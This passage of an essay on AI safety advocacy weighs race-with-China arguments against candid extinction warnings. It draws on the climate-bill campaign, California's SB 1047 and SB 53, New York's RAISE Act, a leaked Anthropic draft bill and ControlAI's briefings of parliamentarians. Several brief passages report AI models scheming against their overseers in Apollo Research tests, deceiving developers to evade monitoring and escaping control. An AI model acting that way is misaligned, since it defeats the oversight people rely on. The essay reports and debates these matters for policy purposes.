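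None of the messages raised legislators' support for the policies. Legislators who read only the story were about a third of a point less willing, on a seven-point scale, to act on the policies than those who read nothing. Acting meant discussing a policy with colleagues, introducing it for debate or asking staff for a brief. In a separate study that autumn, the same messages had increased support among the general public, regardless of party.

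Only about 8% of the legislators invited ended up in the analysis, and the drop in willingness to act was barely statistically significant, so the backfire may not be real. The lack of any gain is more believable, because most of these legislatures had already debated childcare and many members had voting records to protect. Winett and colleagues also point out that legislators have to weigh budgets and that they use stories strategically themselves, which may make them suspicious of other people's stories. AI was in a similar position by 2026, and legislators who have sat through hearings on the race with China have probably heard that story from several people who wanted something from them.

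### The race argument against safety rules

People in Washington believe talk of China gets results. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who calls it an open secret that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The article draws on a forthcoming paper whose authors include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a longtime critic of race rhetoric. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the policy groups whose influence the article describes.

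The best example of a competitiveness argument succeeding is the Biden administration's October 2022 export controls, which restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Some of the people behind the controls took artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, very seriously. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. According to Transformer, officials came to believe that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and they treated chips as a way to hold China back.

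The controls limited a rival but not how American companies develop AI. An advocate worried about extinction might still count them as a win, since less computing power for anyone could slow the approach to superintelligence. A race argument leads naturally to limits on rivals, but it is much harder to use for a rule requiring the leading American developers to stop and test something.

Technology companies recognised early that arguments about competing with China could sway officials. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on work such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, and used the rivalry to argue for more data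 centres, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules on training data.

Critics attacked even the export controls on competitiveness grounds. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Both sides wanted the United States to win, but that shared goal did not settle whether selling chips to China would help.

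Two of the most powerful Republicans in AI policy then used the competitiveness argument against AI safety. J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025) but by building power plants and chip factories.

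Ted Cruz went further at a Senate hearing that May called "Winning the AI Race". He said that America has to beat China, then turned to colleagues who wanted something milder than President Biden's approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). They had proposed tests for discrimination and government documents on best practice. Cruz compared the documents to something out of Orwell and said the country could not let regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", choke innovation. These were about as narrow as safety measures get, and an advocate who had pitched them to him as good for competitiveness would have failed because he thought they would harm it.

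Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, appealed to the same goal for the opposite purpose. She said she was "all for winning" and wanted Congress to pass a bill on AI standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had welcomed regulation at a hearing two years earlier. Asked this time about such standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous".

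Race arguments favour opponents of regulation because a safety rule causes delay immediately, while its benefits to national strength arrive later and need explaining. An opponent only has to show that the rule will slow somebody down, but the advocate has to show that slowing down helps win the race, which sounds odd if she has just told the senator that every month counts. A competitiveness argument is safer with the senator who wanted to sell tested AI to foreign hospitals, because her goal is for customers to trust the product. A testing rule helps with that directly, and a delay from April to June matters less.

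In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) answers opponents of safety rules by appealing to their own goal of national security. He argues that giving up the rules to win the race makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down, and moving faster makes the country safer, and he disputes all three. He notes that the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, so a country that drops its safeguards for a lead may lose the lead within a year and still lack the safeguards. Deregulation could also give the country's enemies access to dangerous tools for biology or hacking.

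This is probably the best version of a competitiveness case for regulation, and advocates making such a case should start with it. But an official who hears that a lead lasts only a few months may conclude that the country needs to move faster. Abiri also relies partly on the record of environmental rules, which he credits with helping to create Tesla, and a senator can reasonably doubt that AI will develop as the car industry did.

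The race argument sometimes loses. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned in 2025 that the United States would fall behind China without it, as Abiri notes. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1 that July, according to Claims Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). Senators could oppose the ban to protect their states' powers or their constituents' children, whatever they thought about China. The vote suggests advocates may do better by appealing to another of an official's goals than by arguing over whose policy would beat China.

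Advocates also have to ask whether the race story is true. Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if no race was under way, because it discourages cooperation and could start a real one. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the idea of a race between the United States and China for global dominance largely a fiction, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He argues that people in the West promote the stronger forms of this idea, and that many of them stand to gain from investment or looser rules. He does see a race to AGI, but mostly between American companies.

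Chinese policy gives some support to the view that China isn't racing to build AGI. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national plan for AI, focuses on using AI across the economy and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI, but they have spent far less on it than their American rivals. What American officials say may lead China to change its plans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if the story of a race becomes widely accepted, China may feel compelled to join one, even if it isn't racing now. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

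This is a serious drawback for an advocate who fears extinction. To get a testing rule, she would be strengthening the belief that makes governments least willing to slow down, and that same belief may later defeat the rule. An advocate who cares mainly about fraud or faulty products gives up much less by using the argument.

### Green jobs and the climate bill

American environmental groups tried an economic message on a much larger scale in 2009 and 2010. President Barack Obama was sympathetic, and his party held large majorities in both houses of Congress. The groups wanted a cap-and-trade law, under which the government limits total greenhouse gas emissions and issues permits that add up to the limit. Companies that can cut their emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to companies that can't.

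Supporters of the House bill chose to lead with jobs. Suzanne Goldenberg reported in the Guardian in 2012 that White House aides had met the leaders of environmental groups in March 2009 and encouraged them to talk about clean energy jobs rather than the dangers of climate change. Bill McKibben, a co-founder of the campaign group 350.org, told the meeting that they would have to talk about climate change sooner or later. The bill was called the American Clean Energy and Security Act, with no mention of climate. Before the vote on June 26, Speaker Nancy Pelosi asked members to remember four words: "jobs, jobs, jobs, and jobs".

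Insiders did much of the bargaining. The United States Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups, had published a blueprint that January, and the House bill followed much of it. Its members expected that if big business accepted a limit on emissions, enough politicians from both parties would too. To keep the support of industries and coal-state Democrats, the bill's sponsors gave away most of the emission permits in the early years. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour.

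The Senate never voted on a cap-and-trade bill. Supporters needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block legislation, and several Democrats from coal and manufacturing states were doubtful. Lindsey Graham, the one Republican helping to write a compromise, left the talks in April 2010. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up on the bill that July.

The jobs message had an obvious weakness in those years. Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, and Republicans answered the promise of new jobs by warning that the bill would destroy existing ones. John Boehner, the House Republican leader, called it a job killer and a national energy tax. A coal miner could picture losing his job much more easily than getting one in a wind turbine factory that did not exist yet. Supporters had mostly stopped talking about the danger, so voters who came to doubt the jobs had little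 other reason to want the bill. AI advocates would later face the same problem when they made arguments about China, and their opponents again had the simpler version of the argument.

In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the best-known diagnosis, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that the insiders had misread the Republican Party. Republican voters and activists had been turning against action on climate change since about 2007, so a Republican senator who made a deal with business leaders and environmental groups risked losing his seat to a challenger from the right, whatever the terms of the deal.

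Skocpol compared the climate campaign with the campaign for health insurance reform, which faced similar opposition and became law in March 2010. Health reformers had also bargained with industry, but they had built a coalition, Health Care for America Now, with organizers in many states who could pressure members of Congress at home. The climate groups had nothing as strong outside Washington. For the next attempt, she favoured making polluters pay for permits and sending the money to citizens as a regular dividend, so that ordinary people would have a benefit to defend.

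McKibben largely agreed that the climate campaign had lacked a movement behind it. Joseph Romm, who edited the website Climate Progress, thought Skocpol had blamed Obama too little. Obama had put far more effort into health care than into climate, and Romm doubted that better organizing by environmental groups could have made up for that. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a president is likely to put more effort into a bill that has a movement behind it. Health reform also offered insurance to people who knew they needed it, whereas cap and trade was meant to prevent harm that would mostly come later.

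Skocpol criticized the lack of organization more than the talk of jobs, so advocates of candour can't cite her paper as proof that the economic message sank the bill. Supporters would have faced the recession, the filibuster and the coal states whatever they said. The message also didn't stop the House from passing the most ambitious climate bill either chamber had ever approved. Supporters never ran a candid campaign for the same bill, so nobody knows whether one would have done better in the Senate or failed sooner in the House.

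## What narrow safety measures gain and what they leave out

Supporters of the 2009 climate bill softened their message but still asked for a limit on emissions across much of the American economy. Many AI advocates soften their request as well as their message, asking for safety reports, audits or whistleblower protections and leaving for later any rule that would stop a company from building superintelligence.

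An advocate who pushes for modest rules assumes that they can pass, that they reduce some risk immediately, and that they produce information and institutions that stronger rules can build on. Her critics mostly accept that such rules can pass but doubt that passing them helps.

### The case for asking for little

Legislatures pass modest AI safety rules. California, New York and Illinois enacted safety laws for the most advanced AI between September 2025 and July 2026. But Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence has little chance in Congress.

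Policymakers also have many inexpensive safety measures left to require. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, once thought that only deep new insights could deal with misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. He now thinks that about 40 measures, none of which seem that hard, would remove much of the problem if companies carried them out, but he has grown more pessimistic about whether they will. SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would get 59%. Outside the AI companies, firms that make DNA to order could check each order for dangerous sequences. The Trump administration's AI plan includes this idea, but as of mid-2026 the law still did not require it.

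One advocate who quotes Shlegeris's list grants that it may not be enough for superintelligence, but argues that reporting and testing rules are how anyone would find out. Companies have little reason to volunteer data that could justify restrictions on them, and some are reluctant even to collect it. A law that requires incident reports gives officials a record to act on. It also makes reading the reports somebody's job, so the government has a few people who understand the subject when something goes wrong.

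An advocate from the Center for AI Policy, which drafted a model bill for Congress, argued for narrow measures in terms of expected value, which weights each possible result by its probability. The group's proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion, less than 1% of the industry's revenue in 2025. Even at a low value of $1 million per life, a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion. A law might also help prevent an engineered pandemic, even if it became obsolete by the time AI was most dangerous.

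This calculation leaves out how a modest law affects the chance of a stronger one. Suppose a reporting law cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and a strong law would cut it by 10 points. If the reporting law makes the strong one five points more likely to pass, it removes another 0.5 points of risk (5% of 10), five times its direct benefit. If it makes the strong law five points less likely, it does more harm than good. The numbers are invented, but with anything like them, a small law's effect on the chance of a larger one matters much more than its direct benefit.

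### How a small law could block a larger one

The 2023 post *AI pause governance advocacy might be net negative* argues that narrow safety measures may block broader ones. In its hypothetical scenario, officials pass rules against AI that helps people make biological weapons, or that users can trick into ignoring its safety training. Companies spend billions of dollars fixing those faults, then keep building more capable systems. The rules do what their supporters promised, but the risk of extinction stays about the same.

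The advocate then has to tell the same officials about a different danger, one she was worried about all along. Some of them accepted the law because they thought their country could enjoy the benefits of AI once the companies had fixed the faults. Now they hear that it still can't, for an unrelated reason. By then, many people may believe the rules exist to solve the original problem, and getting them all to agree to an amendment could be harder than starting from nothing. Advocates call this lock-in. The author also imagines a newspaper reporting that the advocates had hidden their real motive from the politicians they befriended.

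The post also warns that a government that hears how dangerous AI could be may want it for itself. The author expected intelligence agencies to focus far more on the parts about capability than on the parts about danger. The author has since noted that the post still communicates something useful but no longer fully represents their views.

An advocate can ask for a small rule and still be open about the large risk, as a commenter pointed out under the post. ControlAI's statement for British parliamentarians already combines the two. An advocate who does the same has no secret for a newspaper to expose. She still has the problem of fit, though, because a rule about testing covers only testing, however she argued for it.

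Another commenter thought even flawed regulation would help by establishing that AI is an unsafe industry that needs oversight. The commenter assumed an 80% chance that AI develops slowly enough to allow a gradual response. If a gradual strategy works half the time in that case and never otherwise, it has a 40% chance of success, compared with 5% for a drastic strategy that works equally well at either speed. The conclusion depends on the guess that the gradual strategy works half the time when AI develops slowly. If it worked only 5% of the time, its overall chance would be 4%, and the drastic strategy would be slightly better. The post's author thinks the guess is far too hopeful, since a few extra months would not be enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

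### What SB 1047 would have required

Both sides cite California's SB 1047 but disagree even about what was in it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes a bill that more or less required annual safety reports. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls the bill "a light touch, commonsense measure" that wrote companies' existing promises into law. It also quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who supported the bill and wanted "legislation with real teeth".

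The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to Governor Newsom, would have required much more than annual reports. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a plan explaining how the developer would test for danger and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm". The bill would have prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of the model causing one.

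Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale caused by an AI acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

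Soares's summary therefore undersells the bill, but he is right about its language. The legislature's findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which AI might enable "if not properly subject to human controls", but they do not mention extinction.

Earlier versions of the bill were stronger in some ways. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the April version, which would have created a new division of a state agency to oversee developers. In a letter, Anthropic asked legislators to remove or change "broad pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to act against a company for poor safety work before anyone had been hurt. Wiener agreed to much of this in August. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Fines for developers would now require actual harm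 or an imminent threat. The amendments also removed the new division and the penalty of perjury for false statements, and they replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts already used.

Some changes weakened the bill, but the August amendments also required developers to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with some redactions, and set binding rules for auditors. The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9.

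### Two readings of the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Soares's friend, who had helped write it, thought it was slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it was too mild to make sense as a response to the threat of extinction.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill did too much, applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He also warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Soares also worries about false reassurance, though he would be unlikely to recommend a veto.

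The veto supports one reading over the other only if it was more likely under that reading. The friend expected a governor under pressure from industry to reject a bill that asked for slightly too much, and Soares expected politicians to reject a bill whose purpose they didn't understand, so the veto fits both readings. The decision also rested with one governor, who might have signed the same bill in another month. Separating the two readings would have required sending him a weaker bill and a more candid one under the same conditions.

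The veto message is some evidence against the idea that Newsom had missed the point. He wrote about catastrophic harm and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He said he wanted evidence, and he contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. A bill about extinction would have met the same objection. But a governor writes a veto message to justify himself in public, and AI companies and investors had lobbied against SB 1047, so his stated reasons may not have been the deciding ones.

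### The laws that passed

KQED reported that Newsom set up a group of experts the same month and that Wiener wrote his next bill, SB 53, to match the group's findings. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps SB 1047's computing threshold but drops most of the provisions that would have forced a company to change its plans.

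| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to avoid critical harm | The company writes, publishes and follows its own framework |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | A published summary of the risk assessment |
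| Full shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Largest fine for developers | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30%, after harm or imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company big enough to owe it. But SB 53 lets California fine a company for failing to publish a document or report an incident, whereas the amended SB 1047 would have made the state wait for harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new one and its reasons within 30 days.

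Supporters again presented the bill as holding companies to what they already did. Senator Scott Wiener's office said it would turn voluntary commitments into a level playing field. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told KQED that his company already did the kind of safety testing and disclosure that the bill required. This made the bill easy for him to support, but it also means that the law changed little at Anthropic on the day it took effect. The law helps by making it harder for a company to stop these practices later, and it requires any company that had never started to begin. Newsom's office said the law "builds public trust" (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

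SB 53 also gave legislators an answer to Newsom's demand for evidence. A California State Assembly committee quoted an international report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in its analysis. The report warned that early measures might prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI suddenly improved. A law that mainly collects information is a natural compromise between those risks.

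The passage of SB 53 is good evidence for the friend's view of what Newsom would sign. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for targeting only the largest models, but he then signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold, so that objection can't have been decisive. Industry support and lighter duties seem more likely to explain why he signed only the second bill, though AI had also improved by then and the experts he appointed had issued their report. The law's passage doesn't refute Soares, who wanted a more candid bill partly for its effect on the debate.

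The milder law also describes the danger more openly. Its findings name "loss of control" as a possible catastrophe, and its list of reportable incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Wiener asked for less in 2025 but described a larger risk, and Newsom signed the bill. This is some evidence against the view that officials will accept a modest rule only if its supporters keep quiet about losing control of AI, although the law does not come close to saying that everyone might die.

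New York followed a similar path within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that made it much more like SB 53. From January 1, 2027, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the State Assembly, argued much as Wiener had that companies should keep the safety promises they had already made. Hochul said the law built on California's and gave the leading technology states a common standard.

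Illinois went a little further in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, which no other state had done. California's SB 1047 would have required such audits two years earlier.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 advocates saw how a modest law might block a stronger one, when Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine AI companies and their most advanced models. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found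 an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

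Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, which they said would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and feared that it would use up a rare opportunity and prevent stronger regulation. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Anthropic said the draft contained "sensible policies" that it had openly advocated since June, but it conceded that the part on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

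The figures of 50 people and $1 billion also appear in SB 53, where they help define the risks that companies must assess and disclose. Anthropic's draft used them to set the threshold below which the government could not block a model. Politico noticed that the language mirrored California's. A definition that legislators had accepted for a disclosure law was thus reused in a proposal to limit a much more important power. The main concern in the 2023 post was a different one, that officials would lose interest after passing a small law.

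The draft was partly a step forward, since no federal law required outside evaluation of these models, and evaluators could have given Congress information it didn't have. Whether to accept such a bill depends on what would happen otherwise. Advocates could lose a lot by accepting the weaker bill if the FRONTIER Act had a good chance of passing. If Congress was going to pass nothing, the main losers would be the states whose laws the bill overrode.

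### Whether small laws have led to larger ones

State laws became somewhat stricter after SB 53. New York shortened the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, and Illinois added audits. In December 2026, California legislators introduced two more bills. The more important one, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*, would limit the share of computing power that the biggest developers could spend on research into more advanced AI. It would also make a developer wait a set period before using a new model to automate such research. Both rules would start on April 1, 2027. SB 53 could not meaningfully slow AI development, but Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the new bill's sponsors, think this bill could.

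SB 27 applies to "very large frontier developers", a category that extends SB 53's "large frontier developers", so the new bill took at least some vocabulary from the earlier law. Showing that SB 53 made SB 27 possible is harder, because AI improved a great deal between the two and legislators might have proposed limits anyway. SB 27 is also only a bill, and a strong bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 never became law.

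With SB 53, by contrast, a larger request seems to have prepared the way for a smaller law. Wiener first asked for a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, lost, and then won a disclosure law. Newsom wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, and the veto led to his expert group. An advocate who had asked only for disclosure in 2024 might have got it a year sooner, or others might have bargained her down to something weaker.

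Lock-in has already appeared in a technical threshold. SB 53 counts a model as "frontier" only if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, including later training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, December 5, 2026) pointed to Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than that. A reply noted that the company's most powerful models could still be above the threshold. Even so, some very capable models may not be subject to the duties that apply to each frontier model. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the threshold by regulation every year. Under SB 53, California's technology department can only recommend a new one to the legislature, starting in January 2027.

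AI companies are also considering other measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for developers to set limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. SB 27 would apply to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in a year and has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Legislators can evidently correct an outdated number, but only by passing another bill.

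Little of the information that was supposed to justify stronger rules has arrived so far. Starting January 1, 2027, California's emergency services office must publish anonymized, aggregated summaries of AI safety incidents each year. SB 53 exempts the underlying reports from the state's public records law, so the public can't request them, but officials may share them with the legislature.

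## What happens when lawmakers are told about extinction

Under SB 53, officials learn about dangerous AI mostly from company reports, whereas ControlAI's staff brief lawmakers in person. Since December 2024, the staff have been meeting British parliamentarians, explaining that AI could cause human extinction, and asking for a signature. The campaign is the best evidence so far on how legislators respond to a candid message, because the staff made much the same pitch each time and counted the results. But the counts come from ControlAI and people close to it, and nobody gave a similar group of legislators a milder briefing for comparison.

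### Inside a briefing

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. About three staff members emailed parliamentarians and followed up when they got no reply. García Martínez, who gave many of the early briefings, found that the repeated emails angered nobody and that a few people were grateful for them. Just over a third of the first 70 or so parliamentarians were MPs, about as many were in the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

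García Martínez, a policy adviser, opens meetings with parliamentarians by showing them a printed copy of the one-sentence 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, followed by the names of the people who signed it. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Parliamentarians read down the list and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates is on it. She does not open by saying that AI might kill everyone because she expects the reply "How so?", and she would then have to defend a frightening claim on her own authority to someone who does not know her.

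Some parliamentarians suspect the company heads of exaggerating to attract investors. Advocates can answer that independent scientists signed too, that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to do the same.

ControlAI's briefing next covers how AI is made. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but developers train an AI system on huge amounts of data and cannot fully explain what it has learned. ControlAI describes AI as "grown, not built". It also cites an admission by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that people understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work.

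That prepares the listener to hear about loss of control over AI. The visitor can cite Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who said in early 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. She can also describe an experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, in which leading models schemed against the people in charge of them. Some listeners assume that only a conscious or evil machine could scheme, so it helps to correct that assumption first.

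The last part is about politics. ControlAI's polling with YouGov found that 79% of the British public wanted an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release, though a voter could agree with both without ever having thought about extinction. The visitor brings newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe, and then asks the parliamentarian to sign ControlAI's statement.

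García Martínez reports few lawmakers dismissing the idea as absurd. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, saying, "That is what boards are for!" Others despaired of controlling AI when governments could not even get videos of suicides off the internet. Some may have been too polite to voice harsher opinions.

All this is candid, but the claim about extinction comes with a great deal of support. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an official would respond to an advocate who simply declared that everyone was going to die.

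### Why the success rate is hard to read

By mid-May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians briefed had signed. In February 2026 Alfour reported more than 150 briefings and 112 supporters. Many of those supporters had signed without a briefing, so the success rate was lower than the 75% you get by dividing supporters by briefings.

| Date | Briefings | Supporters in Britain | Rate given |
|---|---|---|---|
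| Mid-May 2025 | 70+ British parliamentarians | About a third of those briefed | 1 in 3 |
| January 2026 | 200+ parliamentarians, apparently in several countries | 110+ | About 1 in 2 |
| February 2026 | 150+ British parliamentarians | 112 | None |
| May 5, 2026 | 160+ British meetings | 125 | 48.5% |

lgonza explains that the 48.5% covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when the meeting began. It leaves out anyone who signed by email. If all 160 meetings had been with people who had yet to sign, they would have produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 supporters must have signed some other way. Emails from constituents account for perhaps five to ten of them.

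The rate also rose over time. If a third of the first 70 signed, about 23 people, then the next 90 meetings produced about 55 signatures, or 61%, unless some of the early group changed their minds later. By then the staff had improved the pitch and could show each new parliamentarian a longer list of colleagues who had signed. AI had also become more impressive, and the totals don't show how much each of these changes contributed.

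These rates cover only people who had agreed to spend 45 minutes with a group that warns about AI. ControlAI's supporters make up about 9% of all British parliamentarians.

The foreign totals mix different kinds of people. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026, which seems to be roughly the British total plus about a hundred in Canada and Germany and a few in the United States. For Washington, lgonza counts 18 members of Congress, plus staff from more than 90 congressional offices. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 "members of Congress and staff" in the United States, which combines legislators with aides who cannot vote.

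### Ignorance or unwillingness

Alfour thinks these results show that officials lack information rather than willingness. He says a campaign has to get a politician's attention, inform her, persuade her and then help her act. He considers persuasion the easiest of these steps, since lawmakers already want themselves and everyone else to stay alive. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI meets have never heard of superintelligence. He says other AI policy groups act as though persuasion were the hard part, so they worry about looking respectable and avoid the subject.

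García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks such as drafting a speech.

But about half of the people ControlAI informs still don't sign, even though the statement only calls on the government to keep a promise it has already made. Some may have been loyal to ministers or wary of petitions. Others presumably found the case unconvincing. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, came back from a summit in Delhi with the impression that officials in global policy circles had heard about human-level AI and dismissed it as an American imperial project, an objection that more information about extinction would not address.

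A commenter replied to Alfour that information might be enough to get politicians to sign a vague statement, but that passing a law that costs companies a lot of money would require them to accept a whole view of where AI is going. Alfour answered that he wants a series of public actions, each harder than the last and each verifiable. He is therefore predicting that supporters will go on to do harder things, and there are now several months of evidence on whether they have done so, though his answer doesn't show that persuasion is easy.

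### Soares on embarrassment and confidence

Soares also argues that candour works because listeners copy the speaker's attitude. They treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if an advocate sounds ashamed of it, but are more likely to take it seriously if she talks about it as an obvious and serious threat.

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner with an elected official at which Soares urged the other guests to say what they thought. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much larger worry, that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares has heard the objection that politicians at such dinners say what they think their supporters want to hear.

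His better evidence comes from the search for endorsements of his book with Yudkowsky. He recalls approaching seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said there was no time. Almost everyone the two men could reach through a slight personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also thought the subject important, and most of them endorsed the book. A friend who had helped draft SB 1047 said the endorsements were changing their view of the Overton window, but was still unsure whether a bolder bill would have done better in 2023.

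Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Few celebrities replied to his cold emails, and most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. The authors tried to keep a table of their attempts but didn't manage to maintain it, so the near-perfect record among distant acquaintances is based on memory. Five out of seven is a striking result for a book with that title, but endorsing a book only requires thinking that people should read it, which is a much smaller commitment than a senator makes by voting to restrict the largest companies in the country.

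People can also easily read politicians' remarks about extinction in opposite ways. After J.D. Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if that seemed to be happening. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not also pause. Some of Soares's friends took this to mean that Vance was set on a race, but Soares was encouraged that Vance had engaged with the real problem.

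A nervous advocate who mumbles as she hands an official the 2023 statement should do fairly well if Alfour is right, because the official now has the information, but badly if Soares is right, because she lacks confidence. ControlAI's staff bring both the names on the statement and the confidence, so their results can't show which matters more.

### How much a signature is worth

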